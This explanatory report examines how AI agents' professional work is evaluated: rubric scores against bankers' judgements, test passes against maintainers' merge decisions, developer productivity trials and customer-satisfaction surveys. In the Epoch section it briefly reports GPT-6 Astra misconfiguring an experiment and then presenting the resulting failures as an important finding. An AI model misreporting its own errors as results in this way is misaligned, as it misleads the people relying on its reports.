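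### Why GDPval and the freelance projects gave different pictures

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in 39% of GDPval's comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The type of work is probably the main reason for the gap, though the tests also differ in other ways, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects include much more design, video, audio and 3D work, which requires an agent to operate specialised software and check the result by eye or ear. The agents' few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for interactive charts. The freelance projects also took people longer, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that the newer agents' success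 rates were no lower on projects that took professionals longer.

Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's deliverable. GDPval's graders ranked unlabelled files, whereas the freelance evaluators knew which deliverable came from an AI and had learned about typical AI faults in training, which could have made them stricter. GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison, while the freelance evaluators had a suggested limit of 20 minutes. A short inspection is more likely to miss hidden errors than obvious ones, so more time might have lowered the agents' scores further.

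The difference in the two tests' questions probably affected the scores less than it seems. Both headline figures count work that is at least as good as the professional's, and the freelance test also requires that a client would accept it. This extra condition should rarely change the verdict, because the professional's work is usually acceptable. Scores on both tests might have been higher if evaluators had only judged whether the work was acceptable.

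Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over a digital profession. In November 2026, the same month Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

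## Bankers asked whether they would use the agent's work

The *Remote Labor Index* gave up on detailed rubrics, but *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) used a very long one and compared the rubric's scores with bankers' opinions of the same work.

The test, from April 2026, has 100 tasks like those senior investment bankers give to junior ones. In one, the agent has to build a spreadsheet that shows whether a merger of two defence companies would raise the buyer's earnings per share. Agents can use the client's files, market data and company filings. The tasks took bankers five hours on average, and up to 21.

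At least four bankers worked on each task. One wrote the request, did the work and drafted the rubric. A second reviewed everything, and two more had to accept the result. Committees of bankers had at first struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics varied haphazardly between similar tasks, so the researchers gave the bankers templates, drafts written by a language model, and targets for how much each category of criteria should count. The finished rubrics average 150 criteria.

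### From 150 criteria to one score

Each criterion is a pass or a fail, with a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical):

score = 100 × weight of the criteria passed / weight of all criteria

This is a weighted average, so strengths can offset a flaw that makes the work unusable. Suppose a rubric has 10 critical criteria, 40 major, 60 minor and 40 that are nice to have, for a total weight of 520. A spreadsheet that fails one critical criterion, which has a weight of 10, and passes everything else scores about 98 out of 100. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that even work scoring above 95 can be unfit for a client.

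A serious error often lowers the score by much more than this because it affects several criteria. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to build a merger model that compared three ways of paying for a company. Its merger model scored 22. GPT-5.4 had done the calculations outside the spreadsheet and pasted in the results as fixed numbers, so nothing would update if a banker changed the purchase price.

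A model judge applies the rubrics and can open the files and inspect the formulas. To test it, two bankers marked 1,356 criteria on 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the settled verdicts 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers matched each other 84.6% of the time. As with GDPval, these rates aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a consensus and the second measures agreement with one person. The judge was somewhat lenient. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed, and failed 6.7% of those they had passed. At these rates, an agent that met half the criteria would score about 56% (0.5 × 0.933 + 0.5 × 0.186).

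Nine models attempted the tasks using the same agent software. GPT-5.4 scored highest overall but failed nearly half the criteria. The table shows the average scores on the 51 tasks that required slides.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.5 |
| GLM 5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 44.3 |
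| Grok 4 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 |

The overall ranking hardly changed when Lau and colleagues gave every criterion the same weight. GPT-5.4 stayed first, and no model moved by more than one place. This makes the ranking more credible, but it doesn't show whether a banker could use work that scores 57.

### Turning scores into pass rates

Twenty-one bankers made 172 evaluations of work by two of the models, without using the rubrics. They rated from 1 to 5 how close each deliverable was to something they would send to their boss. A 1 meant that the work was useless, a 2 that it needed extensive repairs, a 3 that it needed moderate editing, a 4 that it needed only a few small changes, and a 5 that the banker would send it unchanged.

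No deliverable received a 5, so the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as acceptable. They then chose 80% as the rubric score that best separated acceptable work from the rest.

The bankers also said whether they would start from scratch or work from the agent's output. The 80% threshold doesn't depend on these answers. A draft that needs moderate edits counts as unacceptable, although a banker might happily work from it.

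GPT-5.4's success rate depends heavily on the definition of success:

| Definition | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Scores above 80%, average of three runs | 16% of tasks |
| Scores above 80% in all three runs | 13% of tasks |
| Meets every critical criterion | 2% of tasks |
| A banker would send it as it is | 0% of rated deliverables |

The 2% is so low partly because an agent has to meet every critical criterion. If a rubric had ten critical criteria and an agent had a 68% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 0.68¹⁰ ≈ 2% of the time.

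### What "3.35 times as likely" means

Deliverables that scored above 80% were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those that didn't. This ratio is called a relative risk, a term from medicine, where the outcome is usually a disease:

relative risk = share acceptable above the threshold / share acceptable at or below it

The following counts are invented to give the same ratio.

| Rubric score | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Share acceptable |
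|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 13 | 19 | 40.6% |
| 80% or below | 17 | 123 | 12.1% |

Deliverables above the threshold are about 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those below it (a relative risk of 0.406/0.121). But most deliverables above the threshold are unacceptable, and 17 of the 30 acceptable ones are below it. Shares of 13.4% and 4% would also give 3.35, so you can't tell from the ratio alone how often high-scoring work is acceptable.

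This affects how to read the 16%. Lau and colleagues interpret a pass rate of 4% as meaning that bankers would consider about 4% of a model's work nearly good enough to send. But some work below the threshold is acceptable and some above it isn't. If p is the share of acceptable work above the threshold, and the relative risk of 3.35 applies to GPT-5.4, the share of all its work that is acceptable is

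0.16p + 0.84p/3.35 ≈ 0.41p

If p is 41%, as in the table, this is 17%, close to the pass rate. If p is 20%, it is 8%, and if p is 90%, it is 37%. The pass rate is useful for comparing models, but it could be far from the share of work that bankers would accept.

### Is a colleague's opinion a high enough standard?

When one banker found a deliverable acceptable, a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept it as when the first had rejected it. The corresponding ratio for the rubric was nearly as high, at 3.35, which suggests that a rubric score can substitute for another banker's opinion.

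The two ratios are probably too imprecise to distinguish. With the counts in the table, the 95% interval for 3.35 runs from about 1.8 to 6.2, and accounting for the same bankers rating many deliverables would widen it. The comparison also favours the rubric, because the researchers chose its 80% threshold, but not the colleague's cut-off, to give the highest relative risk in these same evaluations. The rubric's ratio would probably be lower on new deliverables.

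A bigger problem is that a colleague's opinion isn't very predictive either. Agreement between bankers on the better ratings was well below 50%. If each banker accepts 17% of deliverables, roughly as in the table, a relative risk of 3.68 means that a second banker accepts 44% of what the first accepted and 12% of what the first rejected. When both bankers accept equally often, kappa is the difference between these shares, or 0.32. A second banker's opinion is therefore a rather unreliable measure, and a rubric that nearly matches it is slightly worse.

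Some of the disagreement between the rubric and bankers comes from bankers overlooking things. In a separate study, bankers compared pairs of deliverables without knowing which model had made them. When questioned afterwards, many admitted that they had missed important checks, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet were formulas or fixed numbers. The rubric always includes such checks, so when its score differs from a banker's judgement, the score may be right.

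In that study, bankers comparing GPT-5.4 with Grok 4 preferred the deliverable from the model with the higher rubric score 97.8% of the time. This is weak evidence for the rubric, because GPT-5.4 was so much better that almost any sensible measure would have favoured it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were closer, and bankers agreed with the rubric in 22 of the 29 comparisons that had a winner (75.9%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 88%). For formatting alone, agreement was 51.7%, about what chance would produce, though the rubrics were designed to give formatting less weight than accuracy.

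The rubric can rank models that are far apart, because many of its errors cancel out over 100 tasks. But matching one colleague is too low a standard for deciding whether to send a particular spreadsheet to a client. Under the assumptions above, averaging three bankers' opinions would raise their reliability from 0.32 to about 0.58, by the Spearman–Brown formula, whereas applying the same rubric three times would repeat any mistake in its criteria.

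### Work that scored 65% and still had to be redone

The research group Epoch AI tried a similar approach on its own staff's work in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would have, and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

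The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. Their summary doesn't identify the graders or report how long the revisions would have taken.

The 65% also doesn't mean that the models did 65% of the work, since they may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fixing the limit is easy, but someone has to notice the mistake, run the experiment again and rewrite the conclusions.

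Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which Claude Opus 4.5 attempted a researcher's own work. The article it wrote looked acceptable on the surface but had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher thought it would be better to rewrite it from scratch.

The banking rubrics allow a rough estimate of when repairing a draft stops saving time. A deliverable that meets 65% of 150 criteria fails about 52. If an average task takes a banker 300 minutes, repairing the draft saves time only if each failure takes less than about six minutes to find and fix. A deliverable that meets 80% fails 30, which raises the limit to ten minutes. One broken formula can cause a dozen failures, so some drafts would be much quicker to repair than this estimate. Others, such as the merger model with hardcoded numbers, might need rebuilding.

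Agents do a few tasks well enough for people to hand them over. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks also lowers the average score. If the chart task had counted as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, the leaders' average would have been about 68%.

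### Professionals who score 73.7

Financial professionals' own work can score well below 100. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test from Alibaba Cloud published in August, included real documents by financial professionals in China. On 20 tasks, the professionals' documents averaged 73.7, and the work of three AI agents averaged 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6. All four 95% intervals overlap.

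The professionals' interval, 68.5 to 78.9, implies that scores for single deliverables had a standard deviation of about 11. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, fewer than 30% of the professionals' documents would have scored above 80. The bankers' 80% threshold was designed for different rubrics, and this result shows that applying a threshold to another test can be very misleading.

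The professionals' scores partly reflect how Wang and colleagues built the rubrics. A language model read many documents of the same kind and extracted the standards that at least 60% of them met, so a typical professional document could miss many of the criteria. The score therefore partly measures how closely a document follows common practice. An analyst who leaves out a customary section because the client doesn't need it would lose points.

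So the professionals' score of 73.7 doesn't mean that their work was 73.7% useful, and the agents' scores of about 70 don't mean that their work was 95% as useful. To find out how useful the work was, someone would have to ask the people who use such documents, but Wang and colleagues had no practitioners rate it.

They do report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, but it measures agreement among four model judges, which could agree because they make the same mistakes. The kappa of 0.76 in *BankerToolBench* measures agreement between a model judge and a consensus of bankers, so it is evidence that the judge applies the criteria as professionals would.

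### Choosing criteria because raters agree on them

The high kappa in *FinProBench* is also partly due to selection. During construction, two evaluators, human or model, scored the same deliverable. The method required a kappa of at least 0.75 between them, and criteria with low agreement had to be revised or removed. The final kappa of 0.76 is about what we would expect after this filter.

Revising an ambiguous criterion usually improves it, but the new version may measure something else. Wang and colleagues reject criteria such as "the analysis is deep and thorough" because evaluators have no clear basis for scoring them. They accept a criterion that awards one point for each of four risk measures a report lists. Two judges will nearly always agree on that count, but a report can list all four measures and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

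Removing a criterion can make scores more reliable but less valid. Suppose a report's usefulness depends equally on two unrelated qualities, the accuracy of its figures and the soundness of its advice. A rater's mark for the figures has a reliability of 0.9, and the mark for the advice is noisier. Dropping the advice mark gives a more reliable score than adding the two together, but that score leaves out half of what makes the report useful.

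| Reliability of the advice mark | Reliability of the total | Correlation of the total with usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Advice mark dropped | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If the advice mark has a reliability of 0.5, dropping it raises the reliability of the total from 0.64 to 0.90 but lowers its correlation with usefulness from 0.80 to 0.67. If the mark's reliability is 0.3, dropping it leaves the correlation unchanged, and if it is 0.2, dropping it raises the correlation, because the mark adds more noise than information. The total's reliability rises to 0.90 in every case, so readers can't tell from a published reliability figure whether the score has become a better measure of usefulness.

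In the banking results, the model judge was least accurate on criteria about following instructions, where it passed 39.6% of the items that bankers had failed. Dropping that category would raise the judge's accuracy from 88.2% to 89.1%, but the rubric would no longer check whether the agent had done what the client asked.

Giving the advice mark less weight can work better than dropping it, even when the mark's reliability is only 0.2. The correlation with usefulness is then up to 0.74, compared with 0.67 when the mark is dropped. Averaging three people's advice marks raises the correlation to 0.76.

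Extra raters are expensive. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) evaluated a Google health assistant in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, and had five health coaches rate each of 150 conversations about personal health goals. The 750 ratings took 270 hours, or about 22 minutes each. A team can limit the cost by using several experts only for the criteria that require judgement, and using one rater or a model judge for those that anyone can check by counting.

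## Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers would merge

No program can tell a banker whether a merger model is right, but programmers can often use automated tests, which come close to doing this for code. A test runs code on a known input and checks the result, so evaluators can calculate a coding agent's task completion rate without asking anyone's opinion. People also judge the same code. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change, and developers known as maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official version. Their decision is similar to a reasonable client's decision about whether to accept work, except that maintainers have to maintain the code afterwards.

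METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review of the same code.

### Eighteen tasks and no mergeable change

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent never saw the tests that came with the developers' solutions. Over repeated attempts, its code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

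METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. They knew an agent had written the code and compared each attempt with the human solution. An attempt counted as mergeable only if it had none of five problems.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
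| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

None of the 15 changes was mergeable. Even a rule that allowed any two of the problems would have rejected them all, because every change had at least three. But only four of the changes had passed the tests. If 53% of changes that pass the tests were mergeable, there would still be about a 5% chance that all four were unmergeable.

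The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, so the average for the 11 that failed must be about 48 minutes. Since the original developers took 78 minutes per task, a change that passes the tests might save two-thirds of the time, not counting review. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they didn't come from the projects' own developers.

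Some changes that fail tests can be fixed quickly. Hypothesis generates test data and lets programmers register their own recipe for a type of data. One of the agent's changes to Hypothesis ignored those recipes and failed two tests, but METR thought it would take only 20 minutes to fix. A stdlib-js change whose core function worked needed 30 minutes, because it lacked adequate tests and documentation and broke the formatting rules.

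### Four maintainers and 296 changes

For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The tasks were 95 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real reports of bugs and missing features. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had already attempted them. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the models' changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests.

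The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that had already been merged into the same projects. METR told them that some of the changes came from people, but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer might remember a merged change or recognise an AI model's style. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, though they knew that the code had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests. In the first study, missing tests had counted against every change that passed.

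Averaged over the five models, the share of changes that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had fewer changes that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more that failed only on code quality, so its acceptance rate was barely higher. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

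### Maintainers who reject merged code

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human changes, or 32 of 47, although every one of them had already been merged. METR therefore treats 68% as the most that any agent could expect from these reviewers, and rescales:

adjusted rate = share of changes accepted / 0.68

An agent whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test results stay as they are, because all the human changes passed the tests. This reduces the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. The underlying rates follow from the two gaps:

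| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

So maintainers rejected about six in ten of the changes that passed the tests, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as "roughly half".

METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 changes, its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. That uncertainty alone would put the adjusted gap anywhere between 16 and 29 points. If the maintainers recognised some of the human changes and approved them for that reason, the true figure is lower than 68% and the gap is smaller.

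Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good changes that maintainers reject, but it also assumes that they never accept bad ones. If they accept 10% of the bad changes that pass the tests, the mergeable share is about 29%, not 33%, and the gap grows to 28 points. METR could have estimated how often maintainers accept bad changes by including human changes that the projects had previously rejected.

Many of the rejected human changes seem to have needed only small corrections. Maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and the human changes averaged 90%. If a rating of at least 80% counts as success, about 85% of the human changes succeed, and the raw gap between tests and maintainers falls from 34.9 points to 23.8. These ratings take the place of the first study's repair times, but they can't be converted into minutes, because the last 10% of a change could be a renamed variable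 or a redesign.

### The four combinations of completion and rating

A test result and a human verdict on the same change can combine in four ways. The shares below are estimates from METR's raw results, rounded to whole numbers. Only the second example is real, and it comes from stdlib-js.

| Tests | Maintainer | Share of attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Accepts | 23% | A four-line fix for a crash on empty files, in the project's usual style |
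| Pass | Rejects | 35% | A function that cuts text without splitting emoji: it works, but it ignores an existing helper function and lacks documentation |
| Fail | Accepts | 2% | A correct fix whose error message differs by one word from the message in the test |
| Fail | Rejects | 41% | A fix in the wrong function, which leaves the bug in place and breaks another feature |

The 2% is the least certain figure. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 reported problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. METR hadn't chosen these changes at random.

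With these shares, test results match maintainers' decisions on about 64% of attempts. Chance alone would produce 46% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.3. Maintainers would reject nearly every change that fails the tests, but passing is a much weaker sign that they would accept it.

When the tests and a reviewer disagree, either could be wrong. A maintainer might reject working code because it is hard to maintain, which the tests don't check, or because that maintainer is fussy. A change that a reviewer likes might fail because of a bad test. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular solution can be too strict, and Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. But the reviewer may also have missed a bug. The hypothesis change that ignored programmers' own recipes was short and tidy, and someone skimming it could easily have approved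 it.

### Second attempts, other projects and newer agents

The main objection to reading these rejections as failures, which METR itself raises, is that the agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. The fault can be small, as in a C++ task from a later benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), by Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, describes the task. The agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The agent failed the task for this, though it could probably have fixed the fault after a one-sentence comment.

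Comments take reviewers' time, though. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents increased coding productivity, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so part of the gain did not carry through to the firms' software output. Even when an agent can easily repair a rejected change, a reviewer may need a lot of time to find the fault.

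Standards for merging code also differ. In METR's second study, the adjusted gap was 43 points for pytest, 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn. The difference between pytest and scikit-learn is too large to be sampling error, but pytest had only one maintainer in the study, so it's unclear whether the project or that reviewer is stricter. All five projects in the two studies are established and have many users. The owner of a small private tool might merge code that these projects' maintainers would reject.

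The third reply is that newer agents may do better, since the most recent model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. In the study, the pass rate on tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they were released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the data can't show whether the gap was growing.

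More than 20 maintainers wrote the criteria for the 150 tasks in FrontierCode, a later benchmark. The criteria include "blockers" that would stop a merge, and a change that fails any blocker scores zero. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all the tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. Whether even a single model writes mergeable code therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Tests and a model judge apply the criteria, so the scores are predictions of what maintainers would decide.

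### Developers who believed that AI had made them faster

Maintainers in these studies judged code that someone else had submitted, whereas users of AI tools are often asked how much the tool helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such answers in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, so the trial covered AI-assisted work rather than agents working alone.

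| | Effect of AI on time per task | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The 95% interval for the measured effect is 2% to 39% more time. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for this using forecasts the developers made before the random assignment.

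Developers logged their own time on each task, and the researchers had screen recordings to check against. These logs were inconsistent with the developers' overall impression. Developers could judge fairly well how long a task would take, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. The effect of AI is harder to judge because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and has to imagine the alternative.

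Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. A tool that makes work less tiring could feel faster than it is. Developers who call it useful because it saves effort aren't wrong, but their answers don't measure how long the work took.

### Newer tools and an experiment that people avoided

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

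In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues call these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

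This kind of selection hides the largest gains. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 10% less time with AI and the other half take 50% less, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer holds back 60% of the second group, the remaining tasks show a saving of only 21%. Logging time had also become harder, because developers often did other work while an agent ran. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

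Developers had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where developers had expected AI to help most.

Self-reports are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both answers can be accurate, since someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken days but has little value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

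One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI. METR did this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigning participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and giving them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The outcome was the program's running time, so it didn't depend on anyone's impression. But because everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

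### Time saved and the quality of finished work

The trial is strong evidence against measuring time saved by asking developers how much time AI saved them, at least for experienced developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. It didn't test how well people judge finished work. A maintainer reviewing a change can see the whole change and doesn't have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. Maintainers' verdicts have their own weakness, as the 68% acceptance rate for merged code shows.

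However, some ratings of finished work include a guess about time. Bankers who said whether they would work from an agent's draft or start again were partly predicting how long the repairs would take. METR's researchers made a similar prediction when they estimated that a change that passed its tests would need 26 minutes of repairs. An evaluator can easily check such guesses by timing people as they repair a random sample of drafts and do similar tasks from scratch. Customers answering a satisfaction survey may also be rating the answer, the time it seemed to save, or both.

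## Customers rating a support agent

Collecting ratings from customers costs a company far less than collecting them from experts, because it only has to add a question to the end of a chat. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. The agents deal with card delivery, overdue debt, credit limits, card management and questions about the bank's products. When an agent gets stuck, it transfers the customer to a person.

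Companies like Nubank follow four measures:

1. The satisfaction score (CSAT) comes from a question such as "Were you satisfied with the help you received?", which customers answer on a short scale.
2. The net promoter score (NPS) measures how likely customers are to recommend the company. In its usual form, customers answer from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who give a 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give a 6 or lower. Nubank uses a version called tNPS, which it asks for right after a support contact.
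3. The self-service rate is the share of cases resolved without a human.
4. Task success is the share of cases in which the agent did what the customer needed.

An NPS gain in points can be larger than the percentage of customers whose ratings improved, because a customer who moves from the bottom group to the top one counts twice. A gain of 37 points could come from as few as 18.5% of customers. Gupta and colleagues publish live results for tNPS and the self-service rate, but not for task success.

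### How analysts and models score conversations

To test the card delivery agent before release, three operations analysts marked past conversations pass or fail on each criterion and explained why. The majority verdict counted as the correct answer. A program then rewrote the model judge's instructions, using the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations. Under the first instructions, the judge had failed the agent for not collecting an address even when the customer didn't need a new card.

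The last column below is calculated from the published accuracies, on the assumption that the judge passes as many conversations as the analysts do.

| Criterion | Accuracy of always giving the commonest verdict | Judge's accuracy | Judge's kappa with the analysts' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue | 51% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Address collection | 78% | 89% | 0.68 |
| Delivery data check | 57% | 73% | 0.45 |
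| Conciseness | 51% | 77% | 0.54 |

Gupta and colleagues write that people must reach a minimum level of agreement before the company trusts a model judge. They give 0.8 as an example of high agreement but don't report how closely the three analysts agreed. They report kappas between models, which reached 0.95 for one pair on the card reissue criterion. As with the model judges in *FinProBench*, high agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people.

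The address result is also less certain than its published margin of zero suggests, because that margin covers only repeated runs on the same test conversations. The stated 30% test share implies about 27 conversations, so the judge got 24 right, compared with 21 for always giving the most common verdict. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 72% to 96%.

Automated ratings match human ratings less closely on manner than on facts. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. Automated and human ratings agreed 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. If passes and fails were equally common, 60% agreement would give a kappa of just 0.2.

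### Do the judge's scores predict live ratings?

Nubank tried 11 versions of the card delivery agent with real customers. The first could only search help pages or transfer the customer. Versions 8 and 10 reduced the average failure rate in offline tests by about 20 to 25 percentage points, and their tNPS was 37 points higher than the first version's. Version 6 barely improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline scores predict live results.

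The pattern is encouraging, but the 11 versions are all of one agent, so they aren't independent tests. Later versions could look up deliveries and order replacement cards, which would probably please customers regardless of what the judges measured. The team also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so it couldn't learn whether customers would have liked them.

A given drop in failures didn't bring the same rise in tNPS for the other agents. The debt agent's failure rate fell by 3.5 points while its tNPS rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, failures to use account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but tNPS rose by 4.5. A team could therefore use offline scores to choose which version to try next, but would still need a live test to find out how much customers prefer it.

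### When few customers reply

Customers choose whether to rate a support chat, and most don't, whereas experts rate every case they are given. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 support chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Customers rated 17% of them, with an average of 3.57 out of 5. The average across all chats would be 1.4 if every customer who didn't rate their chat had given a 1, and 4.8 if they had all given a 5. The true average is surely somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the 115,243 ratings.

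Pleased and angry customers have more reason to leave a rating than indifferent ones. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases, resolves 800 and fails on 200. If 5% of the customers with resolved cases and 20% of those with failed cases leave a rating, the company gets 40 ratings from each group. Half of the ratings then come from the fifth of cases that failed.

A randomised comparison of two agents doesn't remove this bias, because a better agent also changes who replies. For example, a new version might resolve 900 cases instead of 800, where customers with resolved cases would give 4.5 on average and customers with unresolved cases would give 1.5.

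| Who replies | Average, 800 resolved | Average, 900 resolved | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.90 | 4.20 | 0.30 |
| 5% of resolved cases, 20% of failures | 3.00 | 3.58 | 0.58 |
| 20% of resolved cases, 5% of failures | 4.32 | 4.42 | 0.10 |

So the survey could show nearly twice the real improvement or only a third of it. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many customers replied, so it's hard to say how much of the 37-point gain reflects a change in who answered.

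If the company knows from its records which cases it resolved, it can weight the replies. In the example with 800 resolved cases, the 40 replies from resolved cases stand for 800 customers and the 40 from failures stand for 200, which brings the average back to 3.9. This works only if, within each group, the customers who reply resemble those who don't.

The direction of the bias can vary between companies. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, examined 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, where 6% of customers gave a rating. A language model estimated satisfaction from the text of every conversation. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for customers who gave a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't, so satisfied customers seem to have been more likely to give one at this firm. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimates correlated at about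 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat, and they couldn't be checked for customers who gave none. The researchers also work for the company whose software produced the estimates.

### Passing hard cases to people

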